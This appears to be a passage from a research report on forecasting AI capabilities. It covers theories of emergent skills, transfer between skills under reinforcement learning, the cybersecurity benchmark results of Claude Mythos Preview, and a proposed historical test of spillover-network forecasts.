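The table also implies that complicated tasks need not come much later than simple ones, since needing ten times as many skills adds only 200 to 230 steps to the halfway point. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion using a network that links each piece of text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. If the skills each text requires are a random selection, and models improve with scale in the usual way, competence at combinations of skills grows almost as fast as competence at single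 skills. With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four, far too many for the training text to cover. A model that handled even a tenth of them would have many abilities that nobody had trained or tested. Arora and Goyal nevertheless prefer the term "slow emergence", because performance on most tasks improves gradually.

Overall measures of progress give little warning that a system is about to gain a particular skill. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes a model in which a system learns separate skills one at a time, starting with the most common. It learns each skill abruptly, but its average error falls smoothly because the average covers so many skills. If only one passage in 100,000 requires a certain skill, learning it barely changes the average, even if the skill is dangerous.

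### When isolated pieces join up

Percolation theory describes how separate pieces become connected as random links form between them. Lubana and colleagues used it to explain why a model might suddenly begin to generalise to combinations that were not in its training data.

One experiment used an invented language with 900 entities, such as people and telephones, and 18,000 properties. Its rules allow each class of entity only certain properties, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. A model is trained on only some of the permitted pairs. If those pairs link "man" with "walk" and "stoic", but "lawyer" only with "walk", the model can follow the chain from lawyer to walk to man to stoic and infer that lawyers can be stoic too. It can't make that inference if "lawyer" and "stoic" belong to separate clusters, with no chain connecting them.

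Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties and p the share of all possible pairs that the model has seen. If the pairs are random, a large cluster starts to form when p reaches

p_c ≈ 1/√(E × K)

With 100 entities and 400 properties, there are 40,000 possible pairs, and the threshold is 0.5% of them, or 200. Each entity then has two known properties on average, and each property belongs to 0.5 entities on average. Following the links from an entity to its properties and on to other entities therefore leads to about one new entity. Such chains tend to die out when there are fewer links, but with more links they can keep growing until they connect much of the network.

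At 200 pairs, the largest cluster is still small. At 300, it should contain about 70% of the entities and 40% of the properties. The model could then connect nearly 30% of all possible pairs, having seen fewer than 1% of them. At 400, it could connect more than half.

This is very different from the linear spillover model, in which each extra percentage point of upstream research growth adds the same amount of downstream growth. In the percolation example, the model learns little from the first 200 pairs beyond the pairs themselves, but the next 100 connect more than 11,000. A forecaster who extended the early trend would be badly wrong. So would one who expected the burst just after the threshold to continue, since there are only 40,000 pairs to connect.

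According to the theory, the model must see about √(E × K) pairs before it can generalise, so if new pairs appear at a steady rate during training, quadrupling the number of properties should double the wait. Lubana and colleagues tested this by training a small GPT-style transformer on versions of the language with different numbers of properties. It learned the grammar within about 100 training steps and, at around 1,000, abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. After roughly 10,000 steps, it began to generalise to descriptions it had not seen. The number of steps before this last phase scaled with the square root of the number of properties, as the theory predicted.

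The theory's predictions were less accurate on a related task, putting scrambled sentences back in order. For sentences that depended on the descriptive properties, the wait grew with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so quadrupling the number of properties would make the wait eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities.

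Even in the successful result, the share of correct descriptions rose only from about 15% to between 30% and 35%, though the rate of improvement changed abruptly. That fits percolation theory, in which the large cluster starts from almost nothing and grows continuously once past the threshold. Percolation therefore explains why progress begins suddenly better than it explains a score that jumps from near zero to near perfect.

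The researchers could also calculate the threshold only because they had designed the language. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) applies the same mathematics to skills, where a large connected cluster determines which ones a model can combine. But nobody has listed the skills in a real language model or the links between them.

### The role of chance

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines the model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples, can produce models with different capabilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, failures and successes, with little in between. The clusters remained when the researchers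 replaced strict scoring with a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone can't explain them.

As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, even at sizes where the most common result jumped from failure to success. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive sizes, and a company trains one model of each. There is a 32% chance that only the smallest model fails, which would look like a breakthrough at the second size, and an equal chance that only the largest succeeds, which would look like a breakthrough at the third. The company could conclude from either result that it had found the size at which the capability appears, although the underlying trend is the same. Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size below which every run failed, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

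They also took an existing language model with 500 million parameters, randomly reset part of it 80 times, and retrained each version on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every version scored close to zero. At 10% the versions split into two clusters, and above 20% all scored around the 25% expected from guessing, or better. This jump mostly reflects learning to answer in multiple-choice format, so it is weak evidence about deeper capabilities.

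*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates what changes inside a model at such moments. It uses Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The study covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed. In one task, a model read the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. The others learned it at widely varying times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the paper's plotted example, the probability the model gave to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

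The jump coincided with new attention patterns. A transformer calculates attention in many separate units called heads, each with its own pattern. Just before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly, but just after it, one focused on the previous number and another on the number to copy. When the researchers transplanted the later patterns into the earlier copy of the model, that copy gained most of the ability at once. This is good evidence that the patterns were the missing component.

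Separate experiments on artificial tasks suggest why such patterns take so long to find. A model went longer without progress when it had to search a longer text for the relevant items, and with a long enough text it learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right places, it learned almost immediately. But all the Pythia models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated capabilities arise in the same way.

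### Forecasts from inside the model

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling a jump in a benchmark score "emergence" unless the model has also formed new and simpler internal representations. For early warning, whether this internal change precedes the jump matters more than what the jump is called. The internal change might come first, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a capability can appear suddenly while the mechanisms behind it develop gradually.

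Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to recognize a repeated sequence and continue it as before. Induction relies on an attention head that looks at the previous word, and this head forms first. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, differing only in their random seeds. The order in which the models formed the head almost exactly matched the order in which they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of training.

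A rule that used only the overall training error ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of 50 steps, by which time the jump had practically begun. The internal signal was valuable because it came early. But a simple baseline was already good. Induction appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 steps in every run, so always predicting the midpoint would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. Howe's method did better, with prediction windows only 300 steps wide that contained the correct step in all 15 runs set aside for testing.

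Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on 20 new runs, ten with a wider model and ten with a different language. It was right in 19. To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not develop induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The rule gave no false alarms in those runs.

The rule failed in a harder test. Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous word is useful even without induction, so the head that does this forms whether or not induction will follow. The rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Requiring a second sign, that the model had begun to copy repeated sequences slightly better, eliminated the false alarms. A component with several uses is therefore a poor warning of any one of them. Anyone who treats the spread of a general-purpose AI method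 as a sign of a particular capability faces the same problem.

The fixed interval of 975 steps did not always hold either. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, the gap between the head and the capability more than doubled. But across 80 runs, the signal consistently came about 84% of the way to the capability, so multiplying the signal's time by 1.19 gives a forecast that adjusts to the speed of training. Howe tested a range around this multiple on five new runs at a different learning rate, and the capability appeared within the range in all five.

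*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports a similar result for Pythia. A formula fitted to five Pythia models predicted when a capability would emerge in six others, with a median error of 5% and no error above 25%. Five of the six were variants trained on deduplicated data, so this was not a very demanding test. The study presents the result as a counterexample to the view that timing is random, but both findings can be true, because timing that is unpredictable when training starts may become predictable once part of the mechanism has formed.

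These studies are a long way from providing a warning system for leading models. Howe covered one simple capability in two-layer models, and researchers already knew its precursor. Howe acknowledges that most worrying capabilities have no known precursor. A company that trains a single leading model also has no set of similar successful and failed runs to calibrate an alarm.

### What a warning system would need to know

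To predict a jump, a forecaster needs to know which skills the task requires, how good each must be before the task succeeds, and how close the model is to that level. An error in any of these can change the forecast substantially. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of completing each step of a ten-step task, and its failure rate on each step halves every year. In roughly 14 months, it will succeed at each step about 93% of the time and complete the whole task half the time. A forecaster who thought the task had five steps would expect the model to reach that 50% success rate in 3 months, and one who thought it had twenty would expect it in 26. If the model's current success rate on each step were 80% instead of 85%, it would need 19 months to reach 50% on the ten-step task.

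A spillover network could help identify the required skills by showing which methods a field draws on. But a method that accounts for only 2% of a field's citations may still be indispensable. The network also doesn't identify a critical level, and a count of papers doesn't measure how close a model is to one. That information has to come from testing models on the separate parts of a task or examining their internals.

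## Does improving one AI skill improve others?

Training a language model on one kind of problem often makes it better at others, but the effect depends heavily on the skill and the model. In experiments on small models, training on almost any kind of reasoning problem raised mathematics scores, whereas logic puzzle scores rose much only when models trained on those puzzles directly. Some of this apparent transfer comes from models learning to present their answers properly. The results could also be explained by one general ability that raises most scores together, without any links between particular skills. It is also unclear which explanation applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model whose cybersecurity skills were well ahead of trend.

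### Training on answers that a computer can check

The experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. Nobody has to write out the reasoning, because only the result is scored.

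In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training compares the attempts with one another. An attempt with reward R has an "advantage" of

A = (R − average reward for that problem) / (standard deviation of those rewards)

In a simple example, a model makes eight attempts at a problem, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, there is no difference in scores to learn from. The method therefore works mainly by strengthening abilities the model already shows occasionally, and practice in one subject might well strengthen habits that are useful in another.

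### A transfer matrix for four domains

A transfer matrix is a table showing how much training on each kind of task changes performance on every other kind. Ten points on one test may be much harder to gain than ten on another, so it helps to express each entry as a ratio:

T(i → j) = (gain on skill j after training on skill i) / (gain on skill j after training on j itself)

An entry of 1 means training on i helped as much as direct practice, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative entry means it did harm.

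Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, report all the scores needed to fill in such a matrix. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that had learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. They trained separate copies of it, each on 5,000 problems of one type (mathematics, science, logic or puzzles). The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. The mathematics test was MATH500, a selection from the MATH benchmark, and the science test was GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions.

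Training on science raised the MATH500 score by 20.8 points and training on mathematics raised it by 25.7, so the entry for science to mathematics is 0.81. The full matrix is:

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Science | 0.81 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Logic | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Puzzles | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

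Math scores rose by at least 18 points whatever the model trained on. Logic scores rose by 77 points when the model trained on logic and by at most 13 when it trained on anything else. Puzzle scores rose by 27 points when it trained on puzzles and by at most 4 otherwise. These effects differ by direction, like the links in a spillover network. Training on puzzles raised science scores two-thirds as much as training on science did, but training on science barely raised puzzle scores.

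Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training text included a lot of mathematics, some science and few puzzles. If so, reinforcement learning on any subject could bring out mathematical ability the model already had, but the model would have to learn to solve the puzzles from scratch. They did not test this explanation.

The order of training matters too. Mathematics training on its own raised the science score, but when it followed science training, the science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. Training on mathematics first and science second gave a science score of 40.8%. A matrix with a single number for each pair of subjects can't represent both results. Companies train their models on many subjects, one after another or mixed together.

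### Learning how to answer

The gains in the science column are poor evidence that the model got better at science. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%, but the untrained model scored only about 10%, presumably because many of its answers were missing or in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Mathematics training raised the score to 20% and logic training to 22%, both still worse than guessing.

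The mathematics column has a similar problem. The untrained model scored about 40% on MATH500 in these tests, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured the same model at 71.6%, which is higher than the best final score behind the matrix (66.3%). Yang and colleagues also report a separate evaluation in which the mathematics-trained model scored 82.8%, so it probably did improve, but by less than the matrix implies. In science, Yin and colleagues found no gain from mathematics training, with a score of 43.4% on a selection of GPQA questions both before and after.

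If every kind of training teaches a model to present its answers properly, the resulting gains will make skills look more closely linked than they are. Suppose 15 points of each MATH500 gain came from better presentation. Removing those points would lower the entry for science to mathematics from 0.81 to 0.54, and the entry for puzzles to mathematics from 0.71 to 0.30.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, a base version and an "instruct" version that had already learned to follow instructions. They tested both on grid puzzles, which give clues for working out, for example, who lives in which house. The base version scored 0.3% before training, 31.2% after training on code and 34.6% after training on similar puzzles, so code produced 0.90 times the gain from direct practice. The instruct version started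 at 31.5% and reached only 32.1% after code training, compared with 36.2% after puzzle training, a ratio of 0.14. Most of what the base version gained from code was therefore probably not skill at puzzles.

Formatting can also make training look harmful. Li and colleagues found that code training lowered the base version's MATH500 score from 56.4% to 50.8%, partly because the model began giving answers in inconsistent formats that the scoring program couldn't extract. The instruct version's score rose from 69% to 72% after the same training.

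But better formatting explains only part of the gains. Yin and colleagues separated their model's MATH500 mistakes caused by faulty reasoning from those where the reasoning was correct but the answer was badly formatted. Mathematics training raised accuracy by 8.2 points, of which 7 came from fewer reasoning errors and 1.2 from better formatting. Training on ordinary chat requests raised it by 7.6 points, again mostly through better reasoning.

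### Where the experiments disagree

The fourth experiment used Reasoning Gym, a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) created it for this kind of training and describe it in *REASONING GYM*. The table gives one large effect and one small or negative effect from each study, in percentage points.

| Study | Model | Training problems | A large gain in another skill | A small gain or a loss |
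|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base and instruct | 2,400 to 12,000 per dataset | Code to grid puzzles, +31 (base) | Arithmetic game to code, −46 (base) |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Generated as needed | Algorithms to algebra, +29 | Games to visual patterns, −2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 5,000 per domain | Logic to mathematics, +24 | Science to puzzles, +2 |
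| Yin and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-4B-Base | 5,000 per run | Mathematics to code, +24 | Mathematics to science, 0 |

One of the disagreements is mostly about how similar results are described. Li and colleagues conclude that mathematics training helps with puzzles, while Yang and colleagues conclude that logic is hard to acquire from other subjects. But both tested knights-and-knaves puzzles, and in each case mathematics training raised the score by about 9 points, or 12% of the gain from training on the puzzles themselves. Li and colleagues report a bigger benefit because their puzzle average also includes grid puzzles, on which the base version started near zero.

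The results on code do conflict. Yin and colleagues found that mathematics training raised the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 58.5% to 82.9%, and the score on a similar test called MBPP from 44.1% to 61.1%. Li and colleagues found that training the base version on varied mathematics problems also raised its HumanEval score, from 70.1% to 82%, but cut its MBPP score from 64.8% to 39.2%. Training it instead on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, cut its HumanEval score to 23.8%. The instruct version's average on the two tests fell from 72.9% to 65.8% after the varied problems and to 70.5% after Countdown.

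Several things could explain this. Countdown is a narrow task, and a model trained only on it may get worse at code. Li and colleagues also gave the model three worked examples on MBPP but none on HumanEval, which might have hurt the performance of a model trained on a different layout. The two teams also used different models and training recipes, and nobody has tested these factors separately.

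The MBPP result also shows a weakness of the ratio, which becomes extreme when direct practice yields little gain. Direct practice on code raised the base version's MBPP score by only 2.6 points, so a loss of 25.6 points after mathematics training becomes an entry of −9.8. On HumanEval, the entry for the same training run is 1.15, which would mean that training on mathematics improves coding more than training on code does. A transfer matrix should show the gains in points beside the ratios and use more than one test for each skill.

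Some of the transfer in Reasoning Gym is hard to explain by links between particular skills. Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, but in a separate test it added only 3.3 points on a game the model had not practised. A skill the model barely learned is unlikely to have transferred so well. The model more likely picked up something general, such as working methodically or giving an answer in the expected form. Stojanovski and colleagues gave a small bonus for correct formatting during training and attribute part of the sharp early rise in rewards to it, although their final scores count only correct answers.

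The same training can also affect models very differently. After training on Reasoning Gym's mathematical tasks, a Qwen model gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark, while a similar-sized model from Meta's Llama family gained 1.1, which is within the margin of error. These four studies rely heavily on Qwen models, so their results may reflect what Alibaba put in Qwen's original training data as much as any general relationship between skills.

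Transfer may also be weaker on harder problems. For chat training, Yin and colleagues used a reward model based on human preferences and never gave it the correct solutions. Chat training was 0.93 times as good as mathematics training on MATH500, but only 0.61 times as good on AIME, a much harder competition. In the other direction, mathematics training was 0.45 times as good as chat training on a test of open-ended requests. Yin and colleagues also found that 1,000 training prompts were enough for most of the gains on checkable tasks, which again suggests that training mainly brought out existing abilities.

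Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, found a similar imbalance when they trained a small model to pick the best of several proposed answers. Training on mathematics improved its choices between programs almost as much as training on code did, but training on code improved its choices between solutions to AIME problems only about half as much as training on mathematics did. Both kinds of training improved its choices between programs only slightly, so the first comparison is imprecise.

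### One ability behind many scores

A common factor, a single underlying level of ability that raises scores on many benchmarks together, could produce much of this without any links between particular skills. Item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams, describes how such a factor would work. A simple version is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 0.1 and a model's capability rises by 10. On a benchmark whose difficulty equalled the model's old capability, the expected score rises from 50% to 73%. On one that is 30 points harder, it rises only from 5% to 12%. Uneven gains are therefore compatible with a common factor, and a sudden jump on one benchmark need not mean that the model has improved at that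 skill in particular.

The four-domain experiment allows a rough comparison of the two accounts. It includes 12 gains from training in one domain and testing in another. The choice of test alone explains about 83% of the variation among these gains. Accounting for some training domains being more helpful overall raises this to 89%. The other 11% is left for links between particular pairs of domains, and some of that must be noise. Twelve numbers from one small model are too few to decide between the accounts, and differences in formatting between the tests probably explain part of the 83%. Still, a forecaster who knew only which tests respond easily to training could have predicted most of the variation in these gains.

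The share of variation that a common factor explains also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose each model's score is its general ability plus a specific skill, and the specific skills have a standard deviation of 5 points. In a sample of weak and strong models whose general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points, the common factor explains 94% of the variation. Among leading models whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 5 points, it explains 50%. A broad sample could therefore understate how useful links between skills are for comparing the best models, which are the most likely to produce a surprise.

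Links between pairs of skills would improve forecasts if they predicted what the common factor leaves unexplained. For example, models that are better at coding than their general level implies might also tend to be better than expected at cybersecurity. That link would be useful if it held for models released after the forecaster estimated it. It might still not be causal, because a company that invests heavily in coding may invest in cybersecurity too. An experiment could check this by training one copy of a model on code and another on mathematics until both reach the same general level. If the copy trained on code were then clearly better at cybersecurity, that would suggest that learning to code improves cybersecurity skill beyond its effect on general ability.

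### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was an estimated three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

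These benchmarks mostly measure exploitation. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also a large advance in finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations rose after the model's release, reaching 262% above the 2025 level in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked data-transfer software, said the model found one minor flaw in it.

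The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. No earlier model had finished the attack, but the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, so part of the jump comes from counting only complete attacks. The institute reports that a later version was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks.

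Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to have its cybersecurity skills, and that they followed from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". In one test, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

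This explanation could support either the network account or the common-factor account. Code, reasoning and autonomy could each be an upstream skill with its own link to cybersecurity. But a model that improves at all three is also more capable in general, which is what the common factor measures.

The AI Security Institute was more cautious about the cause. In a report on GPT-5.5, it said that further increases in cyber skill could follow quickly if that skill is a by-product of broader gains, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder, however, presented the by-product explanation as the institute's finding. Similar results from two companies make a general cause more plausible, but both could also have trained their models on cybersecurity.

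In a blog post, AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that the model was probably the first to have serious reinforcement learning on cybersecurity tasks. Millidge reasons that success in these tasks is easy to check, that there is plenty of free software to practise on, and that Anthropic already had most of the necessary tools from training models to write code and testing them for dangerous skills. Millidge also found the pattern of scores suspicious, because the gains were huge in cybersecurity, substantial in software engineering and smaller elsewhere. Millidge calls the argument highly speculative and claims no inside information. It also contradicts Anthropic's statement, unless the word "explicitly" in that statement leaves room for training on closely related tasks.

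### What a later model adds

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company intentionally avoided training both this model and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares them with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

| Result, from Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
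|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits in a test on browser software | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets with the highest exploitation score | 0 | 4 | 13 |

If Anthropic's account of the training is right, the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 shows that a model can acquire most of these skills without being deliberately trained in them. Opus 5 closed almost the entire gap to Mythos 5 in finding flaws. On the two exploitation tests, it closed 75% and 31% of the gap.

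A common factor alone does not easily explain the remaining difference. Anthropic combines dozens of benchmarks into a general index, on which Opus 5 scores 162.1 and Mythos 5 scores 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. If general ability alone determined skill at exploitation, the two models should be about equally good at it, but Mythos 5 was clearly better. Cybersecurity training could account for the difference. If Anthropic did not train Mythos 5 on cybersecurity, something else that the index misses must matter, perhaps the model's size or its particular strengths in coding.

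The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on text generated by other models, which could have unintentionally passed on some security knowledge. In a blog post quoted by ITPro, Anthropic also said it had experimented with reducing the cybersecurity skills of an earlier model, Opus 4.7, without reducing its other skills as much. If it did something similar with later Opus models, their scores would understate how much general progress improves cybersecurity skills. The experiment also suggests that cybersecurity is at least partly separable from general ability, though Anthropic's description doesn't establish how well it worked.

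### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A common factor, a specific link from coding and targeted training lead to different predictions:

| Evidence | Common factor | Link from coding | Targeted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's lead over trend | Similar in cybersecurity and in general ability | Larger in coding and cybersecurity | Larger in cybersecurity alone |
| Two models with equal general ability | Equal at cybersecurity | The better coder is better at cybersecurity | The one with more security practice is better |
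| Copies saved during training | Cybersecurity improves along with most other skills | It improves while the model practises coding | It improves once security tasks begin |

Some of the lead reflected greater general ability. *Claude Mythos #3*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, notes that Mythos Preview also rose above the trend on Anthropic's general index, and attributes this to its being a larger model. Measuring that general lead in months would show how much the other explanations need to account for. They would have nothing left to explain if the general lead was also seven months, and about five months if it was two. The five-month figure would be uncertain because the interval around Epoch AI's estimate is wide.

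Millidge points to scores that rose most in cybersecurity and next most in software engineering. Targeted training could explain this pattern, but it would fit equally well if better coding skills improved performance in cybersecurity. The pattern could even fit a common factor, if the cybersecurity benchmarks happened to be at the difficulty where scores rise fastest.

Millidge also predicts that, with similar training, existing open models could probably reach Mythos Preview's level within a year. That would show that targeted training can produce these skills, just as Opus 5 shows that general training can produce many of them, but neither result would establish how Mythos Preview acquired them.

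The most direct evidence would be a list of the tasks used in Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, which an independent evaluator could inspect without publishing it. Test results from copies of the model saved before and after each training stage would be nearly as good, and would also help show whether gains in coding improved other skills or a common factor improved them all. Anthropic says it generally tests several such copies of each model, so it may already have these results.

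## Would a spillover network improve on existing forecasts?

A spillover network is unlikely to predict particular AI breakthroughs much better than existing forecasts, but it might help evaluators decide which capabilities to test first. Nobody seems to have compared such a network with good forecasts of AI capabilities. A fair comparison is possible, but it might take years to give a clear answer because surprises are so rare. Leading AI companies also keep much of the best data private.

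### A fair historical test

For the test, researchers would choose a freeze date, such as 1 January 2022, and build the network only from papers and patents that were public by then, using the categories and vocabulary of the time. Pichler et al. and Krenn et al. both benefited somewhat from later categories or concept lists. If a language model helps build the network, its training data must also end before the freeze date. *Forecasting Scientific Progress with AI* uses similar cutoffs to test language models on 4,760 scientific events.

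The researchers then need a list of capabilities. If they chose it by hand today, hindsight would lead them to include known surprises such as competition mathematics. To reduce this bias, they could find every benchmark on which papers had reported scores for at least three systems before 2022, and draw 200 of them at random. For each benchmark, they would set the target at the score that AI systems had only a 10% chance of reaching within two years if the existing trend continued. Reaching a target would count as a surprise, and if the trend forecasts were well calibrated, AI systems would reach about 20 of the 200. Benchmarks cover only capabilities that somebody had already thought to measure, but a language model whose training ended before 2022 could suggest others without hindsight.

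Next, the researchers would match each capability to fields in the network and record a probability for it before looking at any later scores. They would have to use only data from earlier years to set the rule that turns upstream progress into a probability, and then leave the rule unchanged.

They would also record probabilities from three baselines. The first extrapolates each benchmark's trend, the second predicts each score from a common factor, and the third is the median forecast of a group of experts. The median is harder to beat than a typical expert's forecast. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that medians were more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. But nobody can now ask experts what they would have predicted in 2022, and few of the 200 benchmarks would have forecasts from that time. The network could therefore be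 compared with experts on only a handful of questions, and with the statistical baselines on the rest.

Two further comparisons would show whether the links themselves help. The researchers could rewire the network at random, as Pichler and colleagues did, and see whether it forecasts as well as the original. They could also add the network's signal to the best baseline, because a network that forecasts worse than the baseline by itself may still improve it by adding information the baseline lacks.

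### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose there are ten capabilities and only one arrives:

| Forecast | Chance given to the one that arrives | Chances given to the other nine | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
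| Trend | 10% | 10% each | 0.090 |
| Careful network | 40% | 30% for two, 10% for seven | 0.061 |
| Alarmist network | 40% | 40% for five, 10% for four | 0.120 |

The trend's score is (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 10, or 0.09. Both networks gave the same warning of the capability that arrived, but the alarmist network scores worse than the trend because of its five false alarms.

### Why a few extra catches prove little

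People who want early warning will also want to know how many surprises each method caught. Both methods should issue the same number of warnings in this comparison, because a method could catch every surprise by warning of everything.

The exact McNemar test suits this case because both methods face the same events. It uses only the surprises that one method caught and the other missed, since the rest don't show which method is better. If the methods are equally good, each of these surprises is equally likely to have been caught by either one. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. With three surprises caught only by the network and none caught only by the baseline, it is 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25.

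| Caught only by the network | Caught only by the baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.04 |

To reach the conventional p-value of below 0.05, the network must catch at least six surprises that the baseline misses if it misses none that the baseline catches, or eight if it misses one. Suppose that 30% of all surprises are caught by the network but missed by the baseline, and that the reverse never happens. With 20 surprises, the network would have a 58% chance of catching at least six that the baseline misses. With 25 surprises, that chance would rise to 80%.

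Even these figures are optimistic, because the test assumes that the surprises are independent. A single much-improved language model could push half of the 20 benchmarks past their targets in the same month, and those ten results would be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Repeating the test from several freeze dates would help, but the useful record of AI benchmarks is short, which limits how many dates are available.

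The Brier score uses all 200 benchmarks, so it may detect a modest improvement sooner. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) notes that assessing forecasters across many questions reduces the role of luck. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) criticises a comparison of language models with human forecasters because 30 questions gave it little statistical power. If each question had a 10% chance of a surprise, 30 questions would include only about three surprises.

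### What FUSE and SciCast achieved

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has tried both automated reading of the literature and linked forecasts. Its automated-reading program, FUSE, was meant to solve two problems. Experts needed a great deal of time to spot emerging technical capabilities, and few people checked the results against what later happened (IARPA, *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program*). In 2012, a team led by the defence company BAE Systems began work on software to search millions of pages of text for new trends (Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers*, 2012).

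IARPA's description of FUSE gives its aims but no accuracy figures. A study of fast-growing research topics by Klavans and colleagues, including Dewey Murdick, who had managed FUSE, may be a rough public guide to how well this approach works. Its forecasts did fairly well in computing, but they predicted how many papers would be published. FUSE also worked from published papers and patents, so it could only detect a technology once people had started writing about it.

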